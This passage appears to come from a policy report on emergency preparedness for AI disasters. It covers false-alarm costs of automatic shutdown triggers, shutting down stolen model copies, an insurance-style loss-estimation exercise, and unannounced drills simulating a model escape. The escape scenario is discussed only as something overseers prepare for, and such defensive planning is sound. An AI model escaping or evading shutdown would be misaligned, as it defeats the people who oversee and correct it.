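The trigger will sometimes shut systems down for false alarms. Suppose each automatic shutdown costs $50 million in lost business and only one alarm in 50 is real. Shutdowns then cost an average of $2.5 billion for each real emergency, and the trigger is worth having if acting early averts a larger loss. Companies and officials should know in advance how many false alarms to expect, or they may disable the trigger after the first few.

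Somebody must also have the legal power to order a shutdown and the practical means to carry it out. If thieves have copied a model's weights, switching off the developer's computers won't stop them from running it. Protecting the weights is therefore part of preparing for an emergency, as Wasil and colleagues recommend. Shutting down a copy abroad would require another government's help, which is hard to arrange in a few hours unless officials already know whom to call.

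Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) suggest applying a method from terrorism insurance to AI disasters. Once a year the US Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail, and insurers must estimate what it would cost them. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crashed a cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while others attacked a cloud computing company. Estimated losses from an earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear plants, were more than $240 billion. At least 90% of the relevant insurers respond, and the programme costs only $4–7 million a year.

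The exercise would estimate the size of a loss but not its probability. That estimate is still useful under the cost–loss rule. If an AI disaster would cost $240 billion, a precaution that costs $240 million a year and is sure to prevent it is worth buying whenever the annual risk exceeds 0.1%. Officials would then only have to judge whether the risk was above that figure. Carpenter and colleagues concede that an AI disaster could spread around the world and set off other disasters, which would make its cost much harder to estimate than that of a plane crash. The Hurricane Pam exercise greatly overestimated the deaths but was right about the flooding, which suggests that a rough estimate can still help.

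Plans of this kind are best suited to accidents that leave most of society working. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects AI to cause many such accidents, because people are adding it to systems already too complex for anyone to foresee every failure. Jackson recommends preparations at every level from households to national government, modelled partly on civil defence.

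Drills are the easiest part to test. A developer could stage a mock escape by a model without warning its staff, and record how long they take to notice it, reach someone with the authority to act, and cut off the model's access to computers. If it repeated the drill every few months, it could see whether the plan was making the response faster.
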